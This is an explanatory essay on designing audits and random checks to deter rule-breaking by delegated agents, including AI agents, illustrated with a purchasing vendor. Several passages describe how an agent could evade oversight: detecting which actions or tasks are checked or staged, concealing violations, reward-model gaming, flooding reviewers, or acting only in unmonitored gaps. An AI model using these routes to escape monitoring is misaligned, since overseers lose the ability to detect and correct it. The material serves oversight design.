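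A higher audit rate makes a fine more likely, and it also makes the agent more likely to lose what it gained by breaking the norm. An audited response loses its undeserved score, just as the vendor loses its commission. If the company holds the expected fine at $190 per steered order, the vendor breaks even at a 5% checking rate but loses $30 per order at 20%, because the company cancels more commissions. In this design, frequent checks therefore deter even an agent that ignores risk more effectively. To estimate the size of this advantage, Wang and colleagues trained models with 5% audits that replaced the score but imposed no fine. The win rate was 68.0%, 1.4 points higher than with no audits. When audits also carried a fine, the gain was 4.3 points. The researchers did not run this comparison at 20%.

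The targeted audits checked a response when the reward model scored it much higher than a second reward model did, and they carried a fine of 20. They led to the highest win rate in the table, but the difference from random audits at 5% was within the margin of error. They became more frequent as the two models' scores diverged, so they covered 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%. The gain in win rate per thousand audits was similar, at 0.0028 for random audits at 5% and 0.0026 for targeted ones. Other rules for choosing targets may do better.

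These results come from small models and one pairing of language model and reward model. The sanctions worked through training, where a fine is a number in a calculation, so the results can't show how an agent's owner would respond to the same choice between certainty and severity of punishment.

### Telling language models about checks and penalties

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether language models respond to payoffs that they only read about. They fixed each agent's proposal and evidence, then asked the same model to state its confidence under different payment rules. When the rule rewarded selection alone, average confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the rule also penalised inaccuracy, it rose by only 0.070. Among agents that would not have been selected if they had reported honestly, 95.8% claimed enough confidence to be selected under the first rule and 51.6%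 under the second.

The models did better with a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report. With this tool, only 0.8% exaggerated enough under Zhou and colleagues' rule to change whether the platform would select them, compared with 75.3% under the simpler penalty. The listed payoffs already accounted for the chance of an audit, so the models never had to judge a small risk of a large loss themselves. The experiment shows that language models can act on stated incentives, but not that an unaided model would correctly weigh a 5% chance of a sanction.

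Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, looked for deterrence more directly. They simulated a trader and a risk manager, both using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The trader proposed a trade and could attach four claims that a program could check, such as that the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited a proposal with some probability and approved or rejected it. The trader gained *V* if the proposal was approved and lost *L* if an audit found a violation.

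Bańka and Chudziak audited 30% of proposals in three incentive settings. Their condition for deterrence is the one given above, plus a term for any difference in cost between writing a false explanation and writing an honest one. This term should be small, because the explanations were only about 17 words long. A "bad approval" is an approved proposal that broke the limits.

| *V* | *L* | Detection probability needed to deter | Bad approvals |
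|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Bańka and Chudziak conclude that random audits deter deception even when the temptation is high, but the thresholds suggest a different explanation. With an audit rate of 30%, the probability of detection can't exceed 30%, so a trader interested only in its expected payoff would have misreported in the first two settings. Either the trader didn't reason this way or something else prevented bad approvals.

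The approval rule is one likely cause. Even without an audit, the risk manager approved a proposal only if its claims were in order or its figures were comfortably within the limits. In the main experiment, bad approvals stayed below 1% at every audit rate, including zero. GPT-4.1 may also have been reluctant to make false claims whatever the payoffs. Either explanation would make bad approvals rare with or without audits.

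The experiment with smaller audits supports this reading. When the risk manager checked only one of the four claims, chosen at random, no audit failed, yet bad approvals were just 0.6%. The rate was 1.2% with two claims per audit and 1.0% with four. Bańka and Chudziak take the similar rates as evidence that the mere prospect of a spot check disciplines the trader. But if one claim is false, an audit that happens 30% of the time and checks one claim in four has only a 7.5% chance of catching it, well below all three thresholds. They also say that deception increased without audits when *V* was 2 and *L* was 1, but they report figures for that setting only at a 30% audit rate.

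A clearer test would leave the approval rule unchanged, let the trader gain from violations that the rule doesn't block, and vary the audit rate from below the threshold to above it. If the prospect of an audit deters the trader, violations should fall as the rate crosses the threshold. The study's finding about the claims is firmer. The risk manager approved more than 96% of borderline trades that complied with the limits when it had the claims, and about 9% at most without them.

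### Agents that can anticipate checks or conceal violations

If an agent knows which actions the enforcer will check, a sanction won't deter it from violating norms in the others. A vendor that could identify the 5% of orders due for a check would handle those honestly and steer the rest, earning an average of 0.95 × $200 = $190 per order without any risk, even if the sanction were a million dollars. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* assigns its audits at random, on the grounds that a predictable audit does not restrain an agent that is gaming the system.

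Joshua Gans and Richard Holden's *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026) finds, according to *Blindfold* (2026), that random oversight deters an agent that maximises its own payoff only if the agent cannot learn about the check before it acts. The agent must not know when checks will happen or see any other sign that sets checked work apart. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* explores the benefit of keeping an agent uncertain whether a task is real or a test. Some agents with aims of their own may then reveal themselves during tests, and others may behave as the overseer wants during real work.

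Random checks have to be unpredictable in what they target as well as when they happen. Wang and colleagues draw on Gans and Holden's prediction that an agent that can anticipate a rule will stay just below its threshold, much as taxpayers report incomes just below where a higher rate begins. In their targeted audits, the number of responses just under the audit threshold was 3.7% higher than expected from a smooth distribution. Under random audits, which have no threshold to stay below, the excess was 0.1%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is weak evidence that the model had begun to learn the rule.

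Concealment weakens deterrence even if the selection is perfectly random. Suppose the vendor can spend *k* to make a violation harder to recognise, which lowers the hit rate from *d* to *d*′. It then has three options: to comply, to violate openly, or to violate and conceal. Concealed violations stop paying only when

*pd*′ ≥ (*V* − *k*) / (*V* + *L*).

The $3,800 sanction was just enough to deter a violation at a 5% checking rate with a perfect hit rate. If concealment costs $20 and cuts the hit rate to 20%, a concealed violation earns 200 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 4,000 − 20 = $140 on average. The company would have to check 22.5% of orders to deter it.

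A heavier sanction lowers the required rate, but it also increases the benefit of concealment. The vendor prefers concealed to open violations whenever *p*(*d* − *d*′)(*V* + *L*) is greater than *k*, which becomes more likely as *L* rises. By contrast, records that the vendor cannot alter raise the hit rate for concealed violations, making concealment less useful and the check a stronger deterrent.

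If detected violations drop after the company raises the sanction, violations may have become either rarer or better hidden. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) presents a model in which a training penalty can lead an agent to work honestly on tasks it can solve and conceal its cheating on those it can't. The purchasing company could find out which has happened by re-examining a random sample of orders that passed their checks, using evidence the vendor does not control, such as the suppliers' own records of prices and commissions.

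## Random, periodic and predictable timing

The purchasing company could check all 1,000 orders from one day in every 20, instead of 50 orders every day, and still check 5% of orders. But if the vendor knows that the company always checks the first working day of the month, it can comply on that day and steer orders on the other 19. The company checks no orders on those days, so no sanction can deter the vendor.

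If the company checks one random day each month, the vendor can still predict some unchecked days. For example, if the vendor notices a check on the seventh day, it knows that the remaining 13 days are safe. On average, 9.5 of the month's 20 days come after the check. The company can avoid this by giving each day's orders a 1 in 20 chance of being checked and drawing the result at the end of the day. The vendor then faces a 5% chance of a check every day, whatever happened before. However, the workload becomes irregular, with no checks in about 36% of months and two or more in about 26%.

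Unannounced checks can still be predictable. Inspectors usually visit US nursing homes without warning, but the visits tend to follow a regular pattern. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found that homes put in less effort just after an inspection and more as the next one approached, and that patient survival rose and fell with that effort.

Predictable timing matters less if the check can cover past work. If the company randomly draws 50 orders every night from the whole day's list, the vendor knows when the employee will check but not which orders. Every order still has a 5% chance of being checked, so this is a periodic schedule with random targets. Unpredictable timing matters more when a check shows only the current state, such as whether the vendor's program is using an up-to-date list of suppliers.

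Regular checks also find lasting problems sooner than random ones. Suppose the supplier list goes out of date and stays that way until someone checks it. If the company checks every 20 working days, the average wait is 10 days and the longest is 20. If it has a 5% chance of checking each day, the average wait is 20 days, and there is about a 5% chance that the wait exceeds 59 days. Both methods use the same number of checks over time, but the company may have to choose between keeping the vendor motivated with random checks and finding problems quickly with regular ones.

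### Motivating an agent and learning about it

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) analyse this trade-off for a regulator and a firm. The firm's quality is either high or low and can change at any time. Effort makes high quality more likely, but only the firm knows how much effort it makes. An inspection reveals the firm's current quality to everyone. Between inspections the public estimates quality, and the firm's income is proportional to that estimate, its reputation. There are no fines. The regulator pays for each inspection, commits to a policy in advance, and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

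Effort pays off only at the next inspection, and only if the quality it produced lasts until then. Write *T* for the time until the next inspection, *r* for the rate at which the firm discounts future income, *λ* for the speed at which quality changes and *k* for the cost of effort. The firm makes full effort if, at every moment,

average of e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*) ≥ *q*, where *q* = *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*.

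The left side is close to 1 when an inspection is imminent and close to 0 when it is far away.

Suppose *r* + *λ* is 1 per year and *q* is 0.5. With fixed intervals, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, so the interval can't be longer than ln 2 years, or 8.3 months. Just before each inspection, the left side is almost 1, twice what the regulator needs. If inspections instead arrive at random at a constant rate of *m* per year, the left side is always *m*/(*m* + 1), which is 0.5 when *m* is 1. Random timing therefore keeps the firm working with one inspection a year on average, compared with 1.44 at fixed intervals. Varas and colleagues prove that a constant random rate is the cheapest policy if the regulator cares only about effort.

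The regulator may also need the results, for instance to direct pupils to better schools. An inspection soon after the previous one then provides little new information, because quality has probably not changed. The best policy in this case starts with a quiet period after each inspection, during which the regulator does not inspect. When this period ends, the regulator either always inspects, which makes the policy periodic, or inspects immediately with some probability and otherwise inspects at random at a constant rate. With a quiet period of four months, the regulator in the example would inspect 40% of firms as soon as it ended and the other 60% at random, at an average rate of once a year. The average gap between inspections would be about 11 months, compared with 12 without the quiet period, so the quiet period adds little to the cost.

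If the regulator values information, purely periodic inspections are best when each one is cheap enough. Adding a random element becomes worthwhile when inspections are expensive or when effort is so costly that the firm is strongly tempted to stop. The quiet period after an inspection can also depend on its result. Varas and colleagues note that UK schools with the lowest rating had an inspection every two years, and those with the highest rating every five.

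This model fits delegated work when the agent maintains something, such as the supplier list, and gets more work or freedom if the enforcer thinks well of it. If the company mainly worries that the vendor will neglect the list, the company should check mostly at random. If the vendor has its own reasons to maintain the list and the company mainly needs to know whether to trust the program with larger orders, regular checks are better. The model fits less well if one bad result would end the contract.

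### Work that should succeed and work that should not fail

Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* studies a relationship that does end after a failed check. An agent is assigned a long project and privately chooses at each moment whether to work or shirk. The project finishes with either a breakthrough, which can happen only while the agent works, or a breakdown, which can happen only while it shirks. The agent earns an income as long as the project lasts, and without checks it would rather shirk. The principal commits to a schedule of checks, pays for each one and fires the agent if a check reveals shirking. In the basic version, a check reveals any past shirking, so the agent can't make up for it by working hard just before the inspection.

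Ball and Knoepfle look for the cheapest schedule that keeps the agent working throughout. Checks should come at equal intervals if work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and at random times, at a constant average rate, if it mainly prevents breakdowns. If the two effects are equally strong, both schedules cost the same.

To see why, compare a check in month 6 with one in either month 3 or month 9, chosen by a coin toss. Suppose first that an agent who works has a 10% chance of success each month, and one who shirks never finishes. The principal pays for a check only if the project is still running. A working agent's project has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of still running in month 6, but an average chance of 56% under the coin toss, so the random date costs more on average. It adds almost nothing to the threat, since a shirking agent's project will still be running on either date.

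Now suppose that an agent who shirks has a 10% chance of causing a breakdown each month, while one who works never does. A working agent's project is always still running, so both plans use one check. But a check deters only if the agent still has an income to lose. An agent who shirks until the check has a 53% chance of still having an income in month 6 and an average chance of 56% under the coin toss, so the random date deters more with the same number of checks. Under the coin toss, though, an agent who gets past month 3 without a check knows that none will come for another six months and may start shirking. If checks come at a constant random rate, the agent can never rule out a check soon.

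Predictable checks therefore suit agents that are searching for something, such as the cause of a software fault or a proof of a theorem, where success ends the task. Random checks suit agents that guard against something, such as intruders on a network or a bank exceeding its risk limits. The purchasing agent fits neither description, because steering an order neither completes its work nor ends it suddenly. If the company's records reveal every past violation, the company has no reason under the model to prefer random dates to regular ones, which supports the simple nightly sample.

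Less reliable checks change these results in two ways. First, if shirking only sometimes leaves evidence, an agent that has just passed a check will probably pass another one soon afterwards, so the principal should space checks out. Regular checks are then best even if preventing breakdowns matters slightly more than achieving breakthroughs. If it matters much more, the best schedule is a period without checks followed by random ones, as in the regulator's case. Second, evidence may disappear when the agent goes back to work, so an agent could shirk for most of the interval and clean up before a known date. Random checks are best when evidence disappears quickly, and permanent records make predictable dates safer.

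When there will be only one review, choosing its date involves a different trade-off. In *Midterm Review*, Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider a project where the principal can pay only a limited bonus and so also uses the remaining work as a reward or punishment. A later review has more evidence to go on but leaves less work to give or withhold. A very early review does more harm than good because it reveals almost nothing about effort. An overseer whose main sanction against a software agent is to take away tasks or permissions could face the same trade-off.

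### Inspectors and fish vendors in Chile

In the models, agents understand the policy from the start and do not get better at evading checks. A field experiment in Chile studied vendors who had to learn how inspections worked. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a critically endangered fish, every September, when it reproduces. In 2015 the national fisheries service let researchers choose when and where its inspectors would visit outdoor markets. Vendors caught selling hake paid a $200 fine and lost the fish.

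Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, describe the design. Vendors travel in groups, called circuits, that set up in different neighbourhoods on different days. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to receive inspections and left 23 as a comparison group. They also varied the schedule and the frequency of the visits independently:

| | Several visits a week | One visit a week |
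|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | 19 circuits | 20 circuits |
| Unpredictable schedule | 15 circuits | 29 circuits |

To measure illegal sales without relying on the inspectors' records, the researchers sent "mystery shoppers", who posed as customers and tried to buy hake. The shoppers visited each circuit about three times during the ban. They could tell whether hake was for sale, but not how much vendors sold.

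Inspections reduced illegal sales but did not eliminate them, and unpredictable visits were much more effective than predictable ones. A later version of the study, *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), reports that predictable visits became less effective over time as vendors moved their sales to days and markets where they did not expect an inspector.

More frequent visits also backfired, because vendors learned sooner what inspectors tended to overlook and adapted their sales so that a visit was less likely to end in a fine. Unpredictable, infrequent visits produced the largest reductions.

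Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which a vendor estimates the chance of a visit from past visits and learns from each visit how to avoid a fine. Suppose that selling hake illegally earns $50 a day, the fine is $200 and evasion costs $10. With few visits, the vendor might expect an inspector on 30% of days and know how to avoid only 10% of fines. Selling openly would cost an average of $60 a day in fines, and evasion would save only $6 of that, so the vendor does not sell. With twice as many visits, the vendor might expect an inspector on 60% of days but know how to avoid 70% of fines. The average fine is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 200 = $36 a day, so the vendor can sell at a profit of $4 after paying for evasion.

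This effect depends on checks having weaknesses that agents can learn. More frequent audits helped in the training experiment by Wang and colleagues, perhaps because each audit left less to exploit. The ban in Chile lasted only a month, so slowing the vendors' learning was enough. A purchasing agent works all year, and its vendor may learn from many customers' checks at once. Checking the agent less often would only delay the problem. The company would do better to change its checking method from time to time, or to use evidence that the vendor can't influence.

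Judging by the fisheries service's records, unpredictable schedules appear to have raised the programme's cost by 10%, because inspectors had to be on call for longer. A company that samples saved records avoids this cost, since an employee can open a randomly chosen order at any hour.

### Keeping the draw secret

Suppose the company draws its checking dates for the year at random in January and sends the vendor the calendar. The vendor can then plan around the checks as easily as if they fell on the first of each month, so none of them is a surprise. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) therefore treats how an auditor draws a schedule and whether the auditor discloses it as separate choices.

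The company can still publish its checking rate, as long as it keeps secret which orders it will check until the vendor can no longer change the orders or their records. If it selects the orders only after that point, as in commitment-based sampling, the selection can't leak early. Selecting this late is harder with human inspectors, whose rosters and travel have to be arranged in advance.

An enforcer who adjusts the checking rate in response to past violations has to keep its record of detections hidden. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a setting where opportunities for violations come and go, and the enforcer learns about them only by catching someone. A far-sighted enforcer keeps checking during quiet periods to find out whether conditions have changed, and agents who expect this commit fewer violations. But if agents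 can see the record of detections, they can work out how closely the enforcer is watching, and the enforcer does no better than with a policy that ignores the data. A constant random rate avoids this problem because past detections don't help agents predict the next check.

An enforcer can also combine schedules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that predictable outside reviews give an AI developer time to select documents or influence how its staff behave. It suggests that regular reviews could provide a baseline, with extra reviews after changes that affect risk. But someone has to report such a change, and the developer may disagree with the evaluators about whether it calls for a review. Unannounced random checks don't depend on the developer's report, and they are already standard in nuclear safeguards and in inspections of food and drug manufacturing.

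### Staged tests and checks of real work

An enforcer can also give the agent an artificial task and see what it does. For example, the company could set up a fictitious supplier that offers the program a secret commission. Because such a test is set up before the agent acts, the agent may notice something artificial about it. With real orders, if the company draws its sample after the program has placed them, nothing about an order can reveal whether it will be checked.

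*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models an overseer that runs some tests and then decides whether to give an agent the real task. The agent's aims may conflict with the overseer's, and the overseer can't punish it afterwards. If an agent with conflicting aims recognises the tests, it will pass all of them and then do what it wants in the real task, so the overseer learns nothing from the tests, however many it runs.

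Suppose instead that the agent can't tell tests from the real task and doesn't remember earlier tests. It must then behave well with the same probability, *g*, every time. Say that it gains 1 by misbehaving in the real task, loses 1 by behaving well there, and gets 0 if it never receives the task. If the overseer requires good behaviour in all of *N* tests, the agent's expected payoff is

*g*^*N* × (1 − 2*g*),

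which is highest when *g* = *N*/(2(*N* + 1)). With one test, the agent behaves well 25% of the time, so the test exposes it with a probability of 75%. With four tests, it behaves well 40% of the time in each, and its chance of passing all four is only 2.6%.

Some agents would gain so much from misbehaving on the real task that they would accept it even if they had to behave well most of the time. If misbehaving gained the agent 9 instead of 1, it would accept up to a 90% chance of having to behave well. An overseer might be willing to use such an agent, but can get the full benefit only by committing in advance to a rule for passing the tests.

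An overseer can erase a program's memory by running fresh copies of it. Making the tests realistic may be harder, but they don't have to be perfect. According to *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, an overseer that commits to a rule and runs enough tests can identify almost all agents with conflicting aims, even if the agents get some unreliable clues about which tasks are tests. If the agent remembers everything, the overseer can keep it uncertain by varying the number of tests at random, but only if it commits to doing so. Otherwise, when it was due to hand over the real task without having tested the agent enough, it would be tempted to run another test instead.

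Some staged tests, such as IMMACULATE's queries and the mystery shoppers' attempts to buy hake, are hard to recognise because they copy ordinary work. The purchasing company could build test orders from the previous month's real requests, with the suppliers' prices changed slightly.

Staged tests are most useful for situations that random checks of real work would rarely or never include, and for acts that could do too much harm before a later check. For routine orders, checking real orders afterwards gives more reliable evidence, and the company can use the results to assess its staged tests. Suppose the company finds no violations in 300 staged orders but 9 in a random sample of 300 similar real ones. If the program broke the rule equally often in both, the chance of all 9 violations being in the real orders would be about 1 in 500. Either the program can tell the tests from real orders,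 or the staged orders lack whatever leads it to break the rule.

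## Checking only when resources are free

An enforcer can check whenever it has time to spare, rather than on dates chosen in advance. The platform records each action as it happens, the check joins a queue, and the enforcer works through the queue when it has nothing more urgent to do. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend this for times when "the system is not busy and has enough resources". They worried that enforcing agents might become overloaded if they checked every action as it occurred.

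Suppose the purchasing company's employee mainly answers suppliers' questions and checks orders in between. If the questions leave 5 hours a day free, the 50 checks cost the company almost nothing extra, because it pays the employee for those hours anyway. Hiring someone else to make the same checks would cost $200 a day.

Waiting can also save money when a language model does the checking. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Batch processing*, requests that can wait cost half the normal price, and most batches finish within an hour. OpenAI offers a similar discount to customers who accept slower responses. However, neither company guarantees to process these requests. Anthropic drops any that it has not started within 24 hours, which may happen more often when demand is high, and OpenAI sometimes refuses them for lack of capacity. Customers don't pay for requests that fail, but an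 enforcer has to resubmit them or accept missing checks.

The main drawbacks of waiting are delay and uncertain coverage. If suppliers ship goods after one day, the company can cancel a bad order if the employee checks it the same afternoon, but not if the check waits until the end of a busy week. On days when questions take up all the employee's time, the company checks nothing. The company also has to store the evidence. At 100 kilobytes per order, a year's records take up only 25 gigabytes, but records that include video of an agent's screen would need far more.

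Which orders the employee checks first also matters. If the employee always took the oldest, all 1,000 checks over 20 working days would go to orders from the first day. Always taking the newest would put most checks on orders that arrived just before a quiet period.

### Unchecked hours behind an average rate

Suppose 700 of the 1,000 daily orders arrive in busy hours and 300 in quiet ones, and the employee checks 50 of the quiet-hour orders as they come in. The average checking rate is still 5%, but it is 16.7% in quiet hours and zero in busy ones.

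The average is accurate for violations only if they are spread over the day in the same way as orders. If a share *b* of violations happens in busy hours, the chance that the employee checks any one violation is

(1 − *b*) × 50/300.

This is 5% if 70% of violations happen in busy hours, 1.7% if 90% do, and zero if all of them do.

A vendor might deliberately choose busy hours to steer orders. With a $200 commission and a $1,000 penalty, a 16.7% checking rate is just enough to deter it from steering orders in quiet hours, but it can steer every busy-hour order without risk. The vendor doesn't need to know the employee's timetable, because its own program places the orders and it can see when volume is high.

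Violations may also cluster in busy hours because of haste. A program with many orders to place might accept the first offer it finds instead of waiting for a slow supplier's website. Suppose the program breaks the rule on 2% of busy-hour orders and 0.5% of quiet-hour ones. The true rate is 1.55%, or 15.5 violations a day, but checking only in quiet hours would give an estimate of 0.5%.

### Putting the log in random order

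The company can avoid this bias and still use only free time. It needs to let chance decide which orders to check and let the workload decide only when and how many:

1. Record every order during the day, with the evidence needed to check it, in a form that nobody can alter later.
2. At the end of the day, put the whole list in random order.
3. Whenever time is free, check orders from the top of the list without skipping any.
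4. Stop when the free time runs out, and record the number of checks.

Every order now has the same chance of a check, whatever hour it arrived. An employee with time for 80 checks goes further down the list than one with time for 10, but both examine a random sample of that day's orders. For the sample to stay random, the stopping point can't depend on which orders are at the top of the list, but it can depend on how many questions suppliers asked, or even on the total number of bad orders that day.

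An employee who stopped at the first violation would break this condition. If 1% of orders were bad and the employee made at most 50 checks a day, violations would make up about 4% of the daily sample on average, because samples that contained a violation would be shorter. Abandoning an unfinished check at closing time causes a different bias, since longer checks are more likely to be unfinished, so the employee should complete the last check.

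Combining checks from several days can give the wrong violation rate, because busy days tend to have more orders and fewer checks. Suppose the company checks 20 of 1,400 orders on Monday and 80 of 600 on Tuesday, and the violation rates are 2% and 0.5%. The two days together have 31 bad orders out of 2,000, or 1.55%. The 100 checks find 0.8 violations on average, so the estimated rate is only 0.8%. The company can correct this by weighting each day's result by its number of orders instead of its number of checks.

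Random order doesn't help if the agent can influence how much free time the enforcer has. A vendor that wanted to steer orders could send the employee enough questions to fill 4 of the 5 free hours. The employee would still choose orders at random but would make 10 checks instead of 50, so the checking rate would fall to 1%. A $3,800 penalty is just enough to deter the vendor at a 5% rate, but at 1% the vendor would earn an average of 0.99 × 200 − 0.01 × 3,800 = $160 from each steered order.

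Evidence that expires can bias the sample. If one supplier removes its old offers after two days, an employee who checks on the third day and skips the affected orders will miss violations involving that supplier. The company should save the offers itself, or at least count these orders as undecidable. It should also save the output of an automated checker, since Anthropic makes batch results available for only 29 days.

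Once the list has been shuffled, the company could save storage by deleting the evidence for orders that the employee will never reach. But if a check then found a violation, the company might no longer be able to examine the same vendor's other orders.

### A minimum rate under heavy load

The company can require at least 20 checks a day so that busy days don't go unchecked. On the busiest days, this takes two hours away from answering questions, but it ensures that at least 2% of a day's 1,000 orders are checked and that every day adds data to the estimate of the violation rate.

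If the vendor can tell which days are busy, it will steer orders on those days, so the penalty must deter it even at the minimum checking rate. At 2%, the penalty must be 200 × 0.98 / 0.02 = $9,800. If the vendor cannot tell, only the average rate matters to it, and a 5% average requires a penalty of $3,800. The company therefore has a reason to keep its workload secret, as well as the random draw.

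### Monitoring programs within a fixed overhead

Programmers who monitor running software for errors also have to limit how much the monitoring slows it down. They measure the slowdown as overhead, the extra running time divided by the normal running time. If a program normally takes 100 seconds and takes 110 with monitoring, the overhead is 10%.

In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues let the user set a target for monitoring overhead. A controller continually measures how much time monitoring takes, switches it off when the overhead gets close to the target, and switches it on again when there is room. It tries to keep each interruption as short as possible.

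They tested this on two common programs. One, bzip2, compressed and decompressed a file, which kept the processor busy. The other, grep, searched a large collection of source code and spent most of its time waiting for the disk. The monitor recorded the highest and lowest values that each whole-number variable reached. With the target set to zero, the controller and the unused monitoring code still slowed both programs by 4%. (A second monitor, which looked for neglected areas of memory, had a base overhead of only 1.1%.)

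On bzip2, the simpler of two controllers kept overhead close to the target at every setting from 10% to 140%. On grep, overhead never went above 9%, because at that level the monitor already captured 99.7% of events. Grep left the processor idle often enough for the monitor to check them.

With a target of 10%, the recorded ranges were typically at least 90% as wide as the true ones. This accuracy depends partly on repetition. If a counter goes up by one each time, missing one step hardly affects the recorded range. Purchase orders are less predictable, and checking one may reveal nothing about the next.

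The simpler controller had the same weakness as quiet-hour checking. In bzip2, the most active variable changed 2.5 billion times, while three others changed between 10 and 100 times, all during periods of heavy activity. The controller switched monitoring off for most of those periods, so its accuracy for these three variables was zero.

Huang and colleagues therefore built a second controller that gives each variable its own share of the monitoring time. It was more accurate than the first for variables that changed fewer than 100 times and less accurate for those that changed more than a million times, partly because its calculations took time that could have gone to monitoring. Average accuracy across all variables was similar for the two controllers. The purchasing company could reserve some checks for each supplier, so that those with few orders don't go unchecked on busy days.

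### Estimating what happened in a gap

An enforcer may still be able to estimate whether the program broke a rule while monitoring was off. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) does this with a hidden Markov model, which describes a system as moving between unseen states with certain probabilities. Each state makes some events more likely than others. The model can learn these probabilities from complete logs.

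The paper's example is a rover on Mars that receives commands from Earth. Every command must eventually lead to a report of success, with no report of failure in between. Suppose the log shows that the rover passed a command to an instrument, then has a gap of one event and ends. In the paper's illustrative model, a result follows 93% of the time, and 97% of results are successes. The probability that the rover followed the rule is therefore 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%. A program that ignored the gap would report a violation, because the log contains no success.

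For longer logs, the method tracks every combination of the system's possible state and the rule's status. Each logged event rules out some combinations and makes others more likely. At a gap, the method weights every event that could have happened by its probability. If the number of missing events is unknown, it also averages over the possible numbers.

Stoller and colleagues tested the method on simulated rover logs with an average of 587 events. They learned the probabilities from half of the logs and tested the method on the other half, with 47% of the events removed. To measure accuracy, they grouped the test logs by estimated probability and compared each group's average estimate with the share that had actually followed the rule. The average difference was about 2 percentage points, compared with 31 points when they ignored the gaps and applied the rule to the remaining events.

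The test was easier than most real cases because the method was given the number of missing events and the command each one belonged to. About half of the logs contained violations, and in those logs about 30% of commands broke the rule, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works when violations are rare.

A more serious problem for enforcement is the model's assumption that behaviour in a gap will resemble behaviour observed before. If an agent complied whenever the monitor was on and broke the rule only when it was off, the method would estimate that the agent probably complied throughout. The estimate can help an enforcer decide which gaps to investigate, but it would be weak grounds for a sanction.

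Later methods give the enforcer more control over the gaps in monitoring. In *Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering*, Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues adjust how often gaps occur and how long they last to balance accuracy against overhead. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues use the estimates to decide where to keep monitoring, favoring the parts of a program that seem most likely to break a rule soon.

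Alternatively, the enforcer can select some cases and check each one without gaps. Stoller and colleagues cite a monitor for Java programs that follows some of a program's data objects completely and ignores the rest. It can reach a definite verdict on each object it follows, though following one completely may take more time than sampling events from many.

### When flags outnumber reviewers

A program can often screen every action, but if a person has to review whatever it flags, the flagged actions queue for that person. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model an algorithm that handles most cases itself and sends risky ones to a fixed team of experts. The algorithm should send a case to the experts when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of a review plus the cost of delaying every case that arrives later. A longer queue increases this delay, so the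 algorithm should send fewer cases as the queue grows.

For example, an order with a 5% chance of causing a $400 loss has an expected loss of $20. A review costs $4 of the employee's time. If the queue is empty and the delay from one more review would cost $1, the employee should review the order. If 30 orders are waiting and the delay would cost $25, the employee should let the order through unreviewed.

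Wang and Rachev also consider what happens when the algorithm becomes less reliable, for instance because the cases have changed. It should then pass on more cases for review and let the queue grow for a while. But if it becomes too unreliable, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly. If the purchasing company's program normally flags 40 orders a day, an employee who can review 50 will keep up. If it starts flagging 70, the backlog will grow by 20 orders a day.

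This model assumes that a case's risk doesn't depend on the length of the queue. That is reasonable for medical scans, but not for a vendor that can tell when reviewers are busy and saves its violations for those times. A minimum rate of random checks would limit how much the vendor could gain.

Better detection can make the overload worse. Suppose 10 of the company's 1,000 daily orders are bad, and its program flags 80% of bad orders and 1.2% of honest ones. The employee reviews all of the roughly 20 flags and confirms 8 violations. A more sensitive setting flags 95% of bad orders but also 10% of honest ones, which makes about 109 flags a day. The employee has time to review only 50. If they choose these at random, they confirm only 4.4 violations on average.

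Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, conclude that the false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection when human reviewers are at capacity. They also study a firm that responds to a sanction by redesigning its harmful conduct, so the regulator has to detect it again. A vendor might do this by replacing secret commissions with hidden discounts on its other business. If monitoring is too weak, the firm keeps redesigning, and a moderate increase in monitoring gives the regulator more cases without reducing harm.

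Only an investment above a certain threshold makes the firm stop once the regulator has recognised the conduct. The threshold rises if AI lets the firm redesign more cheaply. A company that buys a slightly better screening tool may therefore see its caseload grow for months without violations falling, and would need to spend considerably more to benefit.

### How violations can protect one another

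If each violation takes up some of the enforcer's time, an agent's chance of being sanctioned depends on how many other agents break the rule. This was not so in the cases discussed earlier. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer analysed this dependence in *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, and Kleiman explained it with a two-person example in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009).

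Obeying a rule costs Al and Bob $10 each. The penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If only one of them breaks the rule, he certainly pays $15, so he would rather obey. If both do, each has a 50% chance of punishment and an expected loss of $7.50, so both would rather break it. Al chooses first and knows that Bob will copy him, so both break the rule, and the enforcer punishes one of them every round. If the enforcer could punish two people per round, both would obey and it would not have to punish anyone.

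The purchasing company can face a similar problem if 20 independent vendors each run one of its agents. Suppose checking an honest order takes 6 minutes and checking a dishonest one takes an hour, because the employee has to document the violation and recover the commission. Each vendor can earn $200 by steering an order and pays $6,000 if the company catches it. The employee has 5 hours a day for checks and picks orders at random.

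| Share of orders steered | Average time per check | Checks per day | Average gain from steering an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 minutes | 50 | −$110 |
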